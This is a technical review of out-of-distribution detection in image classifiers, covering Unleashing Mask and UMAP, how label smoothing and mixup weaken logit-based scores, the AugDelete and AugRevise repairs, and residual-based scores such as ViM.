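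### A higher loss without forgetting

A network can reach the target loss while classifying every training image correctly. Ishida and colleagues note that flooding keeps the training loss above zero, but the network can still memorise every label if the flood level is not too high.

The network that has forgotten 10% of its images has a mean loss of 0.6. A network that gives the correct class a probability of about 0.55 on every image has the same mean loss, so it satisfies the objective equally well, even though it classifies every image correctly and has forgotten none.

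Simply scaling down the logits can produce the second outcome. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a logit of 6.8 and every other class a logit of 0, for a loss of about 0.01. Dividing all the logits by 2.84 raises the loss to 0.6 but doesn't change any predictions. Every input's maximum logit shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of inputs by maximum logit also stays the same. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on that ranking, so a detector that uses the maximum logit would perform exactly as before.

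The energy score behaves much like the maximum logit when one logit stands out, so merely shrinking the logits should barely improve detection with it either. If UM clearly improves detection under the energy score, fine-tuning has probably changed more than the scale of the logits. That would be consistent with forgetting but wouldn't prove it, because flooding might also, for example, make the features smoother or weaken those that familiar and unfamiliar images share.

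A direct way to test whether UM improves detection by making the network forget atypical images would be to compare the training images it gets wrong after UM with those it had not yet learned at epoch 60. A large overlap would support this explanation. A control could reach the same mean loss by fine-tuning on typical images alone while keeping the loss on atypical images low. If detection improved just as much in the control, forgetting atypical images would not explain the improvement.

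### UMAP keeps the original weights

Forgetting can make the classifier less accurate. The second version of the method, UMAP (short for "Unleashing Mask Adopts Pruning"), avoids this by leaving the stored weights alone. It learns a mask that switches some of them off, and uses the masked network only for detection:

$$\min_{m'} \; |L(m' \odot \theta^*) - b| + b$$

Here $m'$ is the learned mask and $\theta^*$ stays fixed. The random mask $m$ from the first part of the algorithm still supplies the target $b$ and is then discarded, while $m'$ remains in use.

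Gradient descent cannot directly adjust a mask entry that must be 0 or 1. Methods that learn pruning masks commonly give each weight a score, keep the highest-scoring weights, and update the scores as if the mask changed smoothly with them.

A deployed system can then use the masked network to compute the detection score and, if the input passes, the full network to assign the label. Accuracy on ID images stays at its original level, except for images the detector wrongly flags. The mask takes one bit per weight, about 3% of the memory of a network stored in 32-bit numbers, but running both networks roughly doubles the computation.

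UM could also keep the original network for labels and use the fine-tuned copy for detection, but this would require storing two full sets of weights. UM therefore loses accuracy only when the fine-tuned copy replaces the original network, and UMAP's advantage here is mostly that it needs less memory.

### Results on CIFAR

The table gives the main results of Zhu and colleagues for DenseNet-101 with the energy score. FPR95 is an average over several OOD datasets.

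| ID data | Network | FPR95 | Accuracy of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 42.7% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | UM | 33.3% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | UMAP | 30.7% | 94.0%, from the original weights |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 78.5% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | UM | 74.1% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | UMAP | 72.2% | 74.9%, from the original weights |

On CIFAR-10, UM rejects 94 more of every 1,000 unfamiliar images and mislabels about 12 more of every 1,000 familiar ones. On CIFAR-100, it rejects only 44 more per 1,000 unfamiliar images and mislabels about 103 more per 1,000 familiar ones.

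Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common OOD images are. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, UM is worthwhile on CIFAR-10 when OOD images make up more than about 11% of the input, and on CIFAR-100 when they make up more than about 70%. These break-even points are approximate because the detector flags 5% of ID images in any case, including some that the network mislabels. Adjusting for this overlap would not make the CIFAR-100 result acceptable for a system that uses the fine-tuned network to classify.

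AUROC did not rise on CIFAR-100 either, so detection must have got worse at some other thresholds. Someone who sets the threshold to accept 80% of ID images instead of 95% might see no benefit.

Chance is unlikely to explain all of UM's gain on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues give two FPR95 figures for a standard DenseNet-101 that differ by 4.4 points, and UM's gain is about twice that. On CIFAR-100, UM's gain is also 4.4 points. UM starts from the same network it is compared with, which removes some of the variation between training runs, but the random mask and the random walk around the target add some variation.

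### The cost on CIFAR-100

Research on machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a finished model, suggests why the accuracy cost is so uneven. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) uses a standard definition of how strongly a training procedure memorises an example $i$:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P_{\text{with}}(i) - P_{\text{without}}(i)$$

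Here $P_{\text{with}}(i)$ is the share of networks that classify the example correctly after training on the whole dataset, and $P_{\text{without}}(i)$ is the share that do so after training on everything except that example. If 95% of networks classify an odd picture of a bird correctly after training on it, but 25% do so without it, its memorisation score is 0.70. A typical picture of a bird might score close to zero, because networks can learn to classify it correctly from the other bird pictures.

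Atypical examples tend to have high scores. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* also cites a theoretical result that memorising labels is necessary for near-optimal accuracy when the data have a long tail (many rare kinds of example). A test image may belong to a kind that appeared only once or twice in training, and a network that has forgotten those images has no other examples of that kind to draw on.

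CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and CIFAR-10 has 5,000. A rare kind of image that appears 20 times in a CIFAR-10 class might appear only twice in a CIFAR-100 class. The network would then rely more on each of those images, so forgetting them should reduce accuracy more. This could explain why accuracy drops by 10.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 on CIFAR-10, although a target loss that is too high for CIFAR-100 could also explain it.

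Atypical samples can still be useful, since one with a correct label can help classification even while it harms detection. A mislabeled one gives the network nothing worth keeping, but UM treats both the same way because it uses only their loss.

### Near-OOD inputs and ImageNet

Zhu and colleagues' method brought almost no improvement when they tested a CIFAR-10 network with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. This is a near-OOD test, and the average result on CIFAR-10 doesn't show this weakness.

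The pickup truck, a CIFAR-100 class, illustrates a likely reason. It has wheels, a cab and a cargo bed, so it shares the most ordinary features of the CIFAR-10 class "truck". Forgetting a few oddly cropped trucks does not make the network respond less to wheels. If late memorisation mainly leads the network to associate unusual shapes and textures with trucks, removing it should help detect out-of-distribution inputs that share those incidental features, but do little for those that really resemble trucks.

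The result also limits how much UM can have recovered. The network may never have had a signal that separates pickup trucks from other trucks, in which case UM had nothing to restore, or its features may contain such a signal in a form that the energy score cannot use. A change in the energy score does not distinguish between these possibilities.

Zhu and colleagues also tested UM on ImageNet, but they started from a pretrained network, so nobody knows whether its detection had peaked early in training. Even a clear gain there could not show that UM restored an ability the network once had, because fine-tuning towards a higher loss might make the network better at detection than it was at any earlier stage.

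### Comparison with simpler remedies

For DenseNet-101 on CIFAR-10, early stopping, weight decay and dropout all fell well short of UM. The best of them, stopping at the highest accuracy, gave an FPR95 of 37.8%, compared with 33.3% for UM in the main results.

On WRN-40-4, UMAP only ties with the stronger weight decay, which reached an FPR95 of 50.2%. A developer about to train a classifier with this architecture could get the same improvement just by increasing the weight decay.

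UMAP still has two advantages. It works on an already trained network, whereas weight decay and dropout require retraining. It also helped on both architectures, whereas the stronger weight decay helped on WRN-40-4 but hurt on DenseNet-101. Without OOD data, someone could not have known in advance whether the stronger weight decay would help or hurt.

Pruning is harder to rule out as an explanation, because UMAP combines it with flooding. UMAP beat UM by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and by just under 2 on CIFAR-100, and part of that lead may come from switching off weights, regardless of the target loss. The pruning method of Cheng and colleagues improved detection without flooding, but it also retrained the remaining weights, so it does not show how much a mask on fixed weights would achieve. Separating the two effects requires comparing UMAP with a mask of the same size on the same trained weights,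 learned with the ordinary loss. The gap between them would measure flooding's contribution.

### Comparison with training on outliers

Outlier exposure shows roughly how much room for improvement remains. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 13.8% for outlier exposure alone and 11.2% when combined with UM.

Outlier exposure lowers the original network's FPR95 by 28.9 points. UM lowers it by 9.4 points and UMAP by 12.0, about a third and two fifths as much, without training on any outliers. But a network with UMAP still accepts more than twice as many unfamiliar images as one trained with outlier exposure.

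These fractions do not measure how much of a lost signal UM recovered, because outlier exposure trains the network on some unfamiliar images and so adds information that ID data may not contain at all. Its benefit also depends on how well the training outliers represent the later ones. An FPR95 of 13.8% is therefore not the limit of what the original network could once achieve, and training for too long does not fully explain the 42.7%.

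Combining the methods adds only a further 2.6 points, but this removes almost a fifth of the remaining errors, which suggests that UM does something outlier exposure does not. However, the combined method no longer uses only ID data.

### How far UM relies on ID data alone

UM uses only training images to fine-tune the network and to measure $b$. However, Zhu and colleagues tuned the mask ratio on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, which are OOD inputs for a network trained on CIFAR.

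This matters more than a minor setting would because the random mask affects fine-tuning only through the target loss $b$. Choosing the mask ratio therefore amounts to choosing $b$. That value determines how much the network forgets, which is the central quantity in the method. Trying several values of $b$ directly and keeping the one that worked best on SVHN would use the same information without a mask.

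The mask would be worth using if one ratio worked well across many networks and datasets, because a developer could then adopt that ratio for a new classifier without looking at any OOD images. A directly chosen value of $b$ is less likely to carry over, because a loss of 0.6 means something different with ten classes than with 1,000. Uniform guessing has a loss of about 2.3 with ten classes and 6.9 with 1,000.

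It is hard to judge how much UM gains from tuning on SVHN. When Lee and colleagues tuned their detector on artificial stand-ins instead of OOD images, it lost less than one point in one case and 34 in another. UM has fewer settings to tune, so it should lose less from the same change. SVHN's house numbers also look quite unlike CIFAR photographs, so a ratio that suits them may favour far-OOD inputs over near ones. This could partly explain why UM brings no improvement when CIFAR-100 is the OOD set.

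One could instead choose the ratio using ID data alone, for example by raising it until accuracy on held-out ID images drops by one point. On CIFAR-10 this would probably give a setting close to the published one, where accuracy dropped by 1.2 points. On CIFAR-100 the rule would stop long before the published drop of 10.3 points, and would most likely lose part of an FPR95 gain that is already small. The rule could also work for UMAP if applied to the masked network, even though that network does not supply the labels.

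### Independent evidence

No independent group appears to have published a rerun of UM or UMAP between 2024 and 2026. Zhu and colleagues released their code, so a rerun would be feasible. The most useful rerun would set the mask ratio without using OOD images and repeat the fine-tuning with different random masks.

The nearest later work, *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025), studies Glow, a generative model that learns how probable images are instead of sorting them into classes. The paper's detection score measures how strongly a single input would change the parameters in each layer. The study trained Glow on each of five image datasets in turn, including CIFAR-10 and the SVHN house numbers, and tested it on the others at various stages of training.

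In many cases the partly trained model detected OOD images as well as the fully trained one, or better. This makes it more plausible that the final stage of training is not always the best one for detection. It gives less support to UM's explanation, since Glow has no class labels to memorise and no decision boundary near which atypical images could lie. Where the two models performed equally well, the result shows only that further training didn't help, which is weaker evidence than a decline would be. *OOD Detection with immature Models* also picks the partial stage for each dataset from a series of checkpoints, so some of the partly trained model's advantage may come from choosing the best of several noisy results.

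## Label smoothing and mixup: refitting the output layer

The training recipe can also weaken detection, and anyone who downloads a trained network inherits its recipe. Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, offers two sets of ImageNet weights, v1 and v2, for several architectures. The older v1 weights come from a simple recipe, which lasts 90 epochs for ResNet-50 (a residual network with 50 layers). PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) describes the newer v2 recipe, which lasts 600 epochs and adds refinements chosen to raise accuracy.

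Xiong, Xu and Yao compared the v1 and v2 weights in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025). For ResNet-50, accuracy rose from 76.18% with v1 to 80.92% with v2, but AUROC under the maximum logit, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD datasets, fell from 83.02% to 72.84%. They report this 10.2-point drop as a 12% decrease, relative to the v1 value. Under the energy score, AUROC fell from 82.68% to 52.88%, where guessing would give 50%.

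Most of the other convolutional networks in the comparison follow the same pattern. WideResNet-50 lost 16 points with the maximum logit as the score, while its accuracy rose by 3 points. The small network MobileNetV2 is a partial exception, because its near-OOD AUROC rose by about 2 points while its far-OOD AUROC fell by 8.

### How the two techniques change the labels

Xiong and colleagues trace most of the damage to label smoothing and mixup. An ordinary label $y$ puts all the probability on the correct class. Label smoothing spreads a share $\beta$ of it evenly over all $C$ classes:

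$$y^{\text{ls}} = (1-\beta)\,y + \frac{\beta}{C}\mathbf{1}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the target is 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each of the others. A network can always lower the ordinary loss slightly by widening the gap between the correct logit and the rest, but the smoothed loss is lowest when the gap is $\log(0.9001/0.0001) \approx 9.1$ and rises if the gap widens further.

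Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion:

$$x^{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda x_1, \qquad y^{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)\,y + \lambda y_1$$

Mixup gives a blend of 70% bird and 30% truck the label 0.7 bird and 0.3 truck. The recipe draws the blending weight $\lambda$ at random from a Beta distribution with parameter $\alpha$, and a larger $\alpha$ makes nearly equal blends more common. CutMix, a variant, pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels by area. The v2 recipe applies either mixup or CutMix at random, and Xiong and colleagues mostly use "mixup" for this combination.

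### Changing one part of the recipe at a time

To find the cause, Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They started from the v1 recipe, added one refinement at a time, and repeated each run with three random seeds. Random erasing blanks out part of an image, and TrivialAugment applies one randomly chosen distortion, such as a change in brightness. The table shows AUROC averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD detection.

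| Recipe | AUROC, maximum logit | AUROC, nearest neighbour | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 87.0% | 86.5% | 86.4% |
| v1 + label smoothing | 84.0% | 86.3% | 86.9% |
| v1 + mixup and CutMix | 85.1% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| v1 + random erasing | 86.8% | 85.8% | 86.5% |
| v1 + TrivialAugment | 86.8% | 85.7% | 87.0% |
| v1 + longer training | 87.0% | 86.5% | 87.0% |
| v1 + weight averaging | 87.8% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
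| v1 + adjusted weight decay | 87.2% | 85.7% | 86.4% |
| v1 + label smoothing, mixup and CutMix | 83.3% | 85.7% | 86.9% |
| v2 (all changes) | 82.0% | 86.6% | 88.1% |

Label smoothing, mixup and CutMix together account for 3.7 of the 5 points that v2 loses when the maximum logit is the detection score. No other single change accounts for more than a third of a point. The nearest-neighbour score, which does not use the logits, performs as well on v2 as on v1.

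Doubling the training from 100 to 200 epochs left AUROC unchanged. This does not contradict the late decline that Zhu and colleagues saw on CIFAR, because each run here has its own learning-rate schedule, and the comparison covers only the end of each run. AUROC could have peaked earlier in either one.

In the recipe, CutMix hurts detection more than the original mixup does. On its own, it lowered AUROC to 82.5%, compared with 86.5% for mixup, although part of that difference comes from the recipe's stronger setting for CutMix. When Xiong and colleagues raised $\alpha$ to 10 for both, the two AUROCs were just under 82% and within a quarter of a point of each other.

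The effect of smoothing strength is less regular. AUROC was 84.0% at $\beta = 0.1$, 84.7% at 0.5 and 81.3% at 0.95, so the paper's statement that more smoothing does more harm holds only at 0.95. Lee and Cheon (2020) found a steadier trend in an earlier study, *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*. Detection got worse as smoothing increased in wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers.

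Results for the whole recipe also depend on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered AUROC under the maximum logit from 89.3% to 84.1%, but TrivialAugment raised it to 93.7%. The complete v2 recipe scored 89.1%, about the same as v1. On CIFAR-100, mixup lowered AUROC by 5 points and label smoothing by only 1.

Leaving out the harmful techniques would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. In PyTorch's breakdown of the 4.7-point gain for ResNet-50, label smoothing contributes 0.32 points, mixup 0.12 and CutMix 0.28, while longer training contributes 1.8. These figures are rough because the breakdown simplifies a search in which the refinements interacted.

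### Why the largest logit shrinks

Write $v_j$ for the logit of class $j$, and $i^*$ for the class with the largest logit. Let $\Delta v$ be the change in the logits after one gradient step on the ordinary loss $L$, and $\Delta v^{\text{aug}}$ the change after one step on the loss $L^{\text{aug}}$ with label smoothing or mixup. Proposition 4.1 of Xiong and colleagues states that

$$\Delta v_{i^*} - \Delta v^{\text{aug}}_{i^*} \;\propto\; \frac{\partial L^{\text{aug}}}{\partial v_{i^*}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{i^*}} \;\ge\; 0$$

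In words, each step with either technique raises the largest logit by less than an ordinary step would, or lowers it.

The derivative of the ordinary loss with respect to the logit $v_j$ is $p_j - y_j$, where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. Label smoothing replaces $y$ with $y^{\text{ls}}$, which adds $\beta(1 - 1/C)$ to the derivative for the largest logit if that logit belongs to the correct class. For example, if a network with 1,000 classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, the ordinary loss still pushes that class's logit up, with a gradient of magnitude 0.05. With $\beta = 0.1$, the smoothed target is 0.9001, so the smoothed loss pushes the logit down with a gradient of magnitude 0.0499.

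The proof for mixup is looser. It rests on a first-order approximation of the mixup loss, which gives the difference between the derivatives as

$$\sum_{k \neq i^*} p_k\left(1 + p_{i^*}\log\frac{p_k}{p_{i^*}}\right)$$

Xiong and colleagues state that this sum is never negative. But it is about −0.1 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and one other class the remaining 0.1. The proposition can therefore fail for images that the network already classifies confidently, so the evidence on mixup is mainly experimental. On ImageNet-200, label smoothing and mixup both lowered the maximum logit, and lowered it proportionally more for ID images than for OOD images. Random erasing and TrivialAugment barely changed it. In a survey of 56 training recipes, Krumpl and colleagues also found that mixup, CutMix and the v2 recipe narrow the range of maximum logits and increase the overlap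 between ID and OOD inputs.

*RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang et al., 2022) offers a simpler explanation of why mixup can hurt OOD detection. A network trained only on blends almost never trains on an unblended image with a single-class label, so it learns to make low-confidence predictions on all images, including ordinary ID ones. For a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, mixup raised accuracy from 96.1% to 97.0% but lowered AUROC for detecting house-number images as OOD from 96.0% to 87.5%.

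This also helps reconcile their result with *On Mixup Training* (2019), which reported that mixup makes networks much less confident on unseen classes and random noise. Lower confidence on out-of-distribution inputs improves detection only if confidence on in-distribution inputs falls less.

### Why unequal shrinkage hurts detection

A uniform drop in the maximum logit would leave the ranking of inputs unchanged, so Proposition 4.2 deals with unequal reductions. Let $s_i$ and $s_o$ be the maximum logits of an ID and an OOD input under the ordinary recipe, and let $r_i$ and $r_o$ be the fractions by which label smoothing or mixup lowers them:

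$$s_i^{\text{aug}} = (1-r_i)\,s_i, \qquad s_o^{\text{aug}} = (1-r_o)\,s_o$$

If $s_i \ge 0$ and $1 > r_i > r_o$, then

$$\delta P = \Pr(s_i \ge s_o) - \Pr(s_i^{\text{aug}} \ge s_o^{\text{aug}}) \ge 0$$

and $\delta P$ grows with $(r_i - r_o)/(1 - r_o)$. Each probability is an AUROC, so $\delta P$ is the loss of AUROC. The reasoning is short. Lowering both groups has the same effect on the ranking as leaving the OOD scores alone and multiplying the ID scores by $(1-r_i)/(1-r_o)$, which is less than one.

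Take four ID and four OOD images, and lower the ID scores by 40% and the OOD scores by 20%:

| | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20, 16, 12, 10 | 11, 8, 7, 5 | 15 of 16 pairs, 93.75% |
| After | 12, 9.6, 7.2, 6 | 8.8, 6.4, 5.6, 4 | 13 of 16 pairs, 81.25% |

A threshold that accepts all four ID images lets in one OOD image before the change and two after it.

The proposition takes the unequal reductions as given and does not explain them. A better explanation comes from work on a neighbouring problem, rejecting ID images that the network is likely to misclassify. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, calculate how much label smoothing adds to the downward push on the largest logit. With $P_{\text{error}}$ as the probability that the prediction is wrong, the extra push is

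$$\beta(1 - P_{\text{error}}) - \frac{\beta}{C}$$

For $\beta = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, this is about 0.1 for a prediction certain to be right, 0.05 for one that is right half the time, and very slightly negative for one certain to be wrong. Label smoothing therefore lowers logits most for the predictions most likely to be right.

Training never applies this push to an OOD input, whose logits change only because it passes through the same weights. The reduction is plausibly smaller than for an ID input that closely resembles well-learned training images. Xia and colleagues have indirect evidence for this from sketches of ImageNet classes, which are familiar in content but unfamiliar in style. They pooled sketches with ImageNet photographs and accepted the most confident 10% of predictions. The accepted predictions included 74 misclassified sketches with ordinary training and 296 with $\beta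 = 0.1$.

Another effect of label smoothing likely explains why the energy score fell so much further than the maximum logit on ResNet-50. Smoothing gives every wrong class the same target, which flattens the other 999 logits on ID images but not necessarily on OOD images. Suppose the logits of each image average zero. An ID image that fits its smoothed label exactly has a maximum logit of 9.1 and an energy score of 9.2. An OOD image whose logits scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 2.5 has a maximum logit of about 8.1 but an energy score of about 9.8. The energy score therefore wrongly ranks the OOD image as more in-distribution than the ID image, while the maximum logit ranks them correctly.

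### AugDelete: refitting the output layer

Xiong and colleagues propose a repair called AugDelete for networks that someone has already trained with these techniques. It freezes the hidden layers and continues training only the output layer, using ordinary labels and no augmentation:

1. Run each training image through the frozen network once and store its feature vector.
2. Starting from the existing output layer, minimise the ordinary classification loss on the stored vectors.

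Refitting the output layer takes 15 epochs, with a learning rate that starts at 0.01. The output layer of ResNet-50 holds about 2 million of the network's 25.6 million weights, and training it on stored features avoids running the hidden layers again at every step. The method needs no outliers, and 20 to 30% of the ImageNet training images were enough for the full improvement.

The table gives AUROC and then FPR95 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. ASH removes or rescales feature activations before the output layer computes the logits. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by a measure of the input's similarity to its nearest training images.

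| Detection score | v1 | v2 | v2 with AugDelete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 83.02% / 53.02% | 72.84% / 84.75% | 83.08% / 63.11% |
| Energy | 82.68% / 53.48% | 52.88% / 89.98% | 81.83% / 65.59% |
| ASH | 83.97% / 49.62% | 53.53% / 90.59% | 81.70% / 65.11% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.64% / 52.50% | 79.91% / 55.09% | 79.91% / 55.09% |
| NNGuide | 86.68% / 44.81% | 65.77% / 72.07% | 77.54% / 58.22% |

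The repair fully restores the maximum logit's AUROC but leaves its FPR95 10 points higher than on v1. This gap comes from the far-OOD datasets, whose images v1 rejects most easily. On those datasets, the repaired network has an FPR95 of 56.2%, compared with 38.2% for v1. On near-OOD datasets, its FPR95 is similar to v1's and its AUROC is higher (78.7% against 76.5%).

Accuracy drops from 80.92% to 80.31%, so most of v2's advantage over v1 remains. A system could avoid this drop by using the original layer for labels and the refitted one for detection, much as UMAP does. This would add one matrix multiplication per image.

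AugDelete also works on other architectures, though not always as well. Xiong and colleagues report that it raised the AUROC of ViT-B-16, a transformer, from 75.9% to 85.9% with the maximum logit as the detection score. For MobileNetV2, it raised AUROC by only 2 points and reduced accuracy from 72.2% to 70.2%, leaving the network below v1 on both.

### Where the loss sits

The nearest-neighbour results suggest that the v2 features still separate familiar from unfamiliar images about as well as the v1 features do. Training a new output layer on ID data alone makes the maximum logit reflect much of that separation. Extra training of the output layer does not improve detection by itself. When Xiong and colleagues applied AugDelete to a v1 network on ImageNet-200, AUROC fell from 87.0% to 86.7%.

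Much of the signal was still present in the relative sizes of the v2 logits, although the energy score did not capture it. GEN, a score that computes a generalised entropy from the predicted probabilities, had an AUROC of 83.31% on v1, 82.46% on v2 and 83.10% after AugDelete. The energy score was close to chance on the same v2 logits. Someone who has only the v2 network could therefore regain most of the AUROC by changing the score, without any training. It is less clear whether FPR95 would also recover. The maximum softmax probability, which like GEN depends only on differences between logits, had an FPR95 of 77% on v2, against 59% on v1 and 60% after AugDelete.

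Xia and colleagues tested another repair that does not change the weights, taken from Cattelan and Silva. It divides each logit vector by a measure of its size and uses the largest normalised logit as the score. This greatly improved the detection of misclassified ID images for networks trained with label smoothing, but made little difference for networks trained without it. Xia and colleagues did not establish whether it has the same effect on the detection of OOD inputs.

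Some of the damage occurs before the output layer. On ImageNet-200, AugDelete regained only 0.9 of the 3 points lost to label smoothing alone, and 0.7 of the 1.9 lost to mixup and CutMix. Xiong and colleagues attribute the remainder to the features, which AugDelete leaves unchanged. NNGuide's AUROC also stays 9 points below its v1 value after the repair, which supports this explanation. But the nearest-neighbour score uses the same features and lost less than a point on ResNet-50, so the features can hardly have lost all the information that NNGuide is missing. They may hold it in a form that a linear layer trained only to classify does not capture.

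Fine-tuning the whole ResNet-50 network for 15 epochs lowered far-OOD FPR95 to 45.5%, compared with 56.2% for refitting the output layer alone. Xiong and colleagues describe the gain from tuning the whole network as marginal, which fits the AUROC figures but not the FPR95 result. For the transformer Swin-T, fine-tuning the whole network gave a far-OOD FPR95 of 51.3%, clearly worse than AugDelete's 37.8%. These results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning can repair features in one network and harm them in another, and a developer without OOD data would not know which to expect.

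### AugRevise: training with a different recipe

AugRevise, the second method of Xiong and colleagues, prevents the damage by training the network from scratch. It keeps random erasing and TrivialAugment, drops label smoothing, and changes how the network learns from blended images. It builds on the loss in Pinto and colleagues' *RegMixup*, which adds the ordinary loss on clean images to the mixup loss, so the network trains on single-class labels as well as mixed ones.

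AugRevise adds a term that pushes clean images to score higher than blends. Let $v$ and $v^{\text{mix}}$ be the logits of a clean image and a blend, and let $m = \max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$ be the larger share in the blend. The term is

$$L_{\text{vs}} = -(1-P_\lambda)\log(1-P_v) - P_\lambda \log P_v$$

$$P_v = \frac{\sum_j e^{v^{\text{mix}}_j}}{\sum_j e^{v_j} + \sum_j e^{v^{\text{mix}}_j}}, \qquad P_\lambda = \frac{m}{m+1}$$

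The term is smallest when $P_v = P_\lambda$, that is, when the clean image's energy score exceeds the blend's by $\log(1/m)$. The formula fixes the ratio of the summed exponentials, although Xiong and colleagues describe it as fixing the ratio of the two maximum logits. The target gap is modest, at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for an even blend, and the term also penalises gaps larger than the target. The blends, made entirely from ID images, stand in for outliers. After training, AugRevise still refits the output layer with AugDelete.

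On ImageNet-200, AugRevise reached an AUROC of 87.9% and an FPR95 of 41.7% under the maximum logit, compared with 87.0% and 46.9% for v1, and was also more accurate. Adding label smoothing back lowered AUROC to 87.2%. The results for ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet show the trade-off between the two methods:

| Network | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 83.0% | 53.0% | 76.2% |
| v2 with AugDelete | 83.1% | 63.1% | 80.3% |
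| v2 after 10 epochs of AugRevise | 84.6% | 54.0% | 79.9% |
| AugRevise from scratch, 100 epochs | 84.8% | 49.1% | 77.7% |

Training from scratch gives the best detection, but accuracy is 3.2 points lower than v2's. Much of that drop may come from training for 100 epochs instead of 600, but the paper includes no 600-epoch run of AugRevise on the full ImageNet to test this. For someone with the v2 weights, fine-tuning with AugRevise for ten epochs looks like the better choice. It brings FPR95 to within a point of v1's and lowers accuracy by one point, although it requires updating the whole network.

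AugRevise from scratch also beats v1, which was trained without label smoothing or mixup. Its margin over v1 is therefore an improvement in training rather than the recovery of a lost signal.

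## What remains in the features, and what ID data can reveal

A network's features can separate familiar from unfamiliar images even when its energy score barely does, as with the v2 weights of ResNet-50. The explanation is partly geometric.

### Directions the output layer ignores

Let $W$ be the matrix whose columns are the class weights $w_c$. Any feature vector splits into a part $h_W$ in the space spanned by those weights and a part $h_\perp$ at right angles to all of them:

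$$h = h_W + h_\perp, \qquad W^\top h_\perp = 0$$

The logits are $W^\top h + b = W^\top h_W + b$. Changing $h_\perp$ does not change them, so no score computed from the logits can depend on $h_\perp$.

Take a network with three features, the classes "cat" and "truck", and no biases. Let the weights be $w_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0, 1)$ and $w_{\text{truck}} = (0, 1, 1)$. The direction $(1, 1, -1)$ is at right angles to both.

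| Input | Features | Logits | Energy score | Length of $h_\perp$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 0, 2) | (4, 2) | 4.13 | 0 |
| Truck | (0, 2, 2) | (2, 4) | 4.13 | 0 |
| Apple | (4, 2, 0) | (4, 2) | 4.13 | 3.46 |

The apple's features equal the cat's plus $2 \times (1, 1, -1)$. All three features differ, but the logits are identical, and the network labels the apple a cat with probability 0.88. A score based on distances between features would easily separate the two.

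Training does not directly control what happens in the ignored directions. The derivative of the usual loss with respect to the features is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\, w_c$$

which always lies in the span of the class weights. An input's $h_\perp$ is therefore a by-product of hidden layers that training adjusted for other reasons. It may be unusual for an unfamiliar input, but nothing guarantees this.

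The account also applies only to networks with more features than classes. A ViT-B/16 transformer trained on ImageNet has 768 features and 1,000 classes, so its output weights can span the whole feature space, leaving no direction without any effect on the logits.

### ViM turns the residual into a logit

Cook and colleagues showed in 2020 that one can alter an image drastically while changing its features only in the ignored directions. The result resembles no training image, but the network still classifies it with high confidence. They proposed a score called NuSA, the length of $h_W$ divided by the length of $h$. In the example above, it is 1 for the cat and 0.63 for the apple.

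Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, recount this work and take a related route. Their method first shifts the origin of the feature space so that the biases drop out of the logits. It then finds the directions in which the training features have the largest spread, called the principal space. The part of a feature vector outside this space is its residual $r(x)$, and ViM turns the length of the residual into an extra, "virtual" logit:

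$$f_0(x) = \alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_i \max_c f_c(x_i)}{\sum_i \lVert r(x_i) \rVert}$$

The sums run over training images. The constant $\alpha$ makes the virtual logit as large, on average, as the highest ordinary logit. ViM then applies the softmax to all the logits and takes the probability of the virtual class as its measure of unfamiliarity. With the sign reversed so that higher means more ID-like, this ranks inputs in the same order as

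$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log \sum_c e^{f_c(x)} - \alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert$$

This is the energy score minus a penalty for the residual. Suppose training images in the example have an average highest logit of 4 and an average residual of 0.5, so that $\alpha = 8$. A cat with a typical residual scores $4.13 - 4 = 0.13$, and the apple scores $4.13 - 27.7 = -23.6$.

The residual differs from $h_\perp$ because the principal space is computed from how ID features vary rather than from the output weights. ID features can vary widely along a direction that doesn't affect the logits, for example with the image background, so an unusual value there is weak evidence that an input is unfamiliar. An unusual value is stronger evidence along a direction in which ID features hardly vary, whether or not that direction affects the logits.

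The table gives results for BiT, a residual network trained on ImageNet. The averages cover four OOD datasets.

| Score | AUROC, textures | AUROC, iNaturalist | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81.1% | 84.5% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| Residual alone | 97.7% | 76.8% | 84.1% | 56.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.3% | 85.7% | 86.6% | 53.3% |
| ViM | 98.9% | 89.3% | 90.9% | 41.5% |

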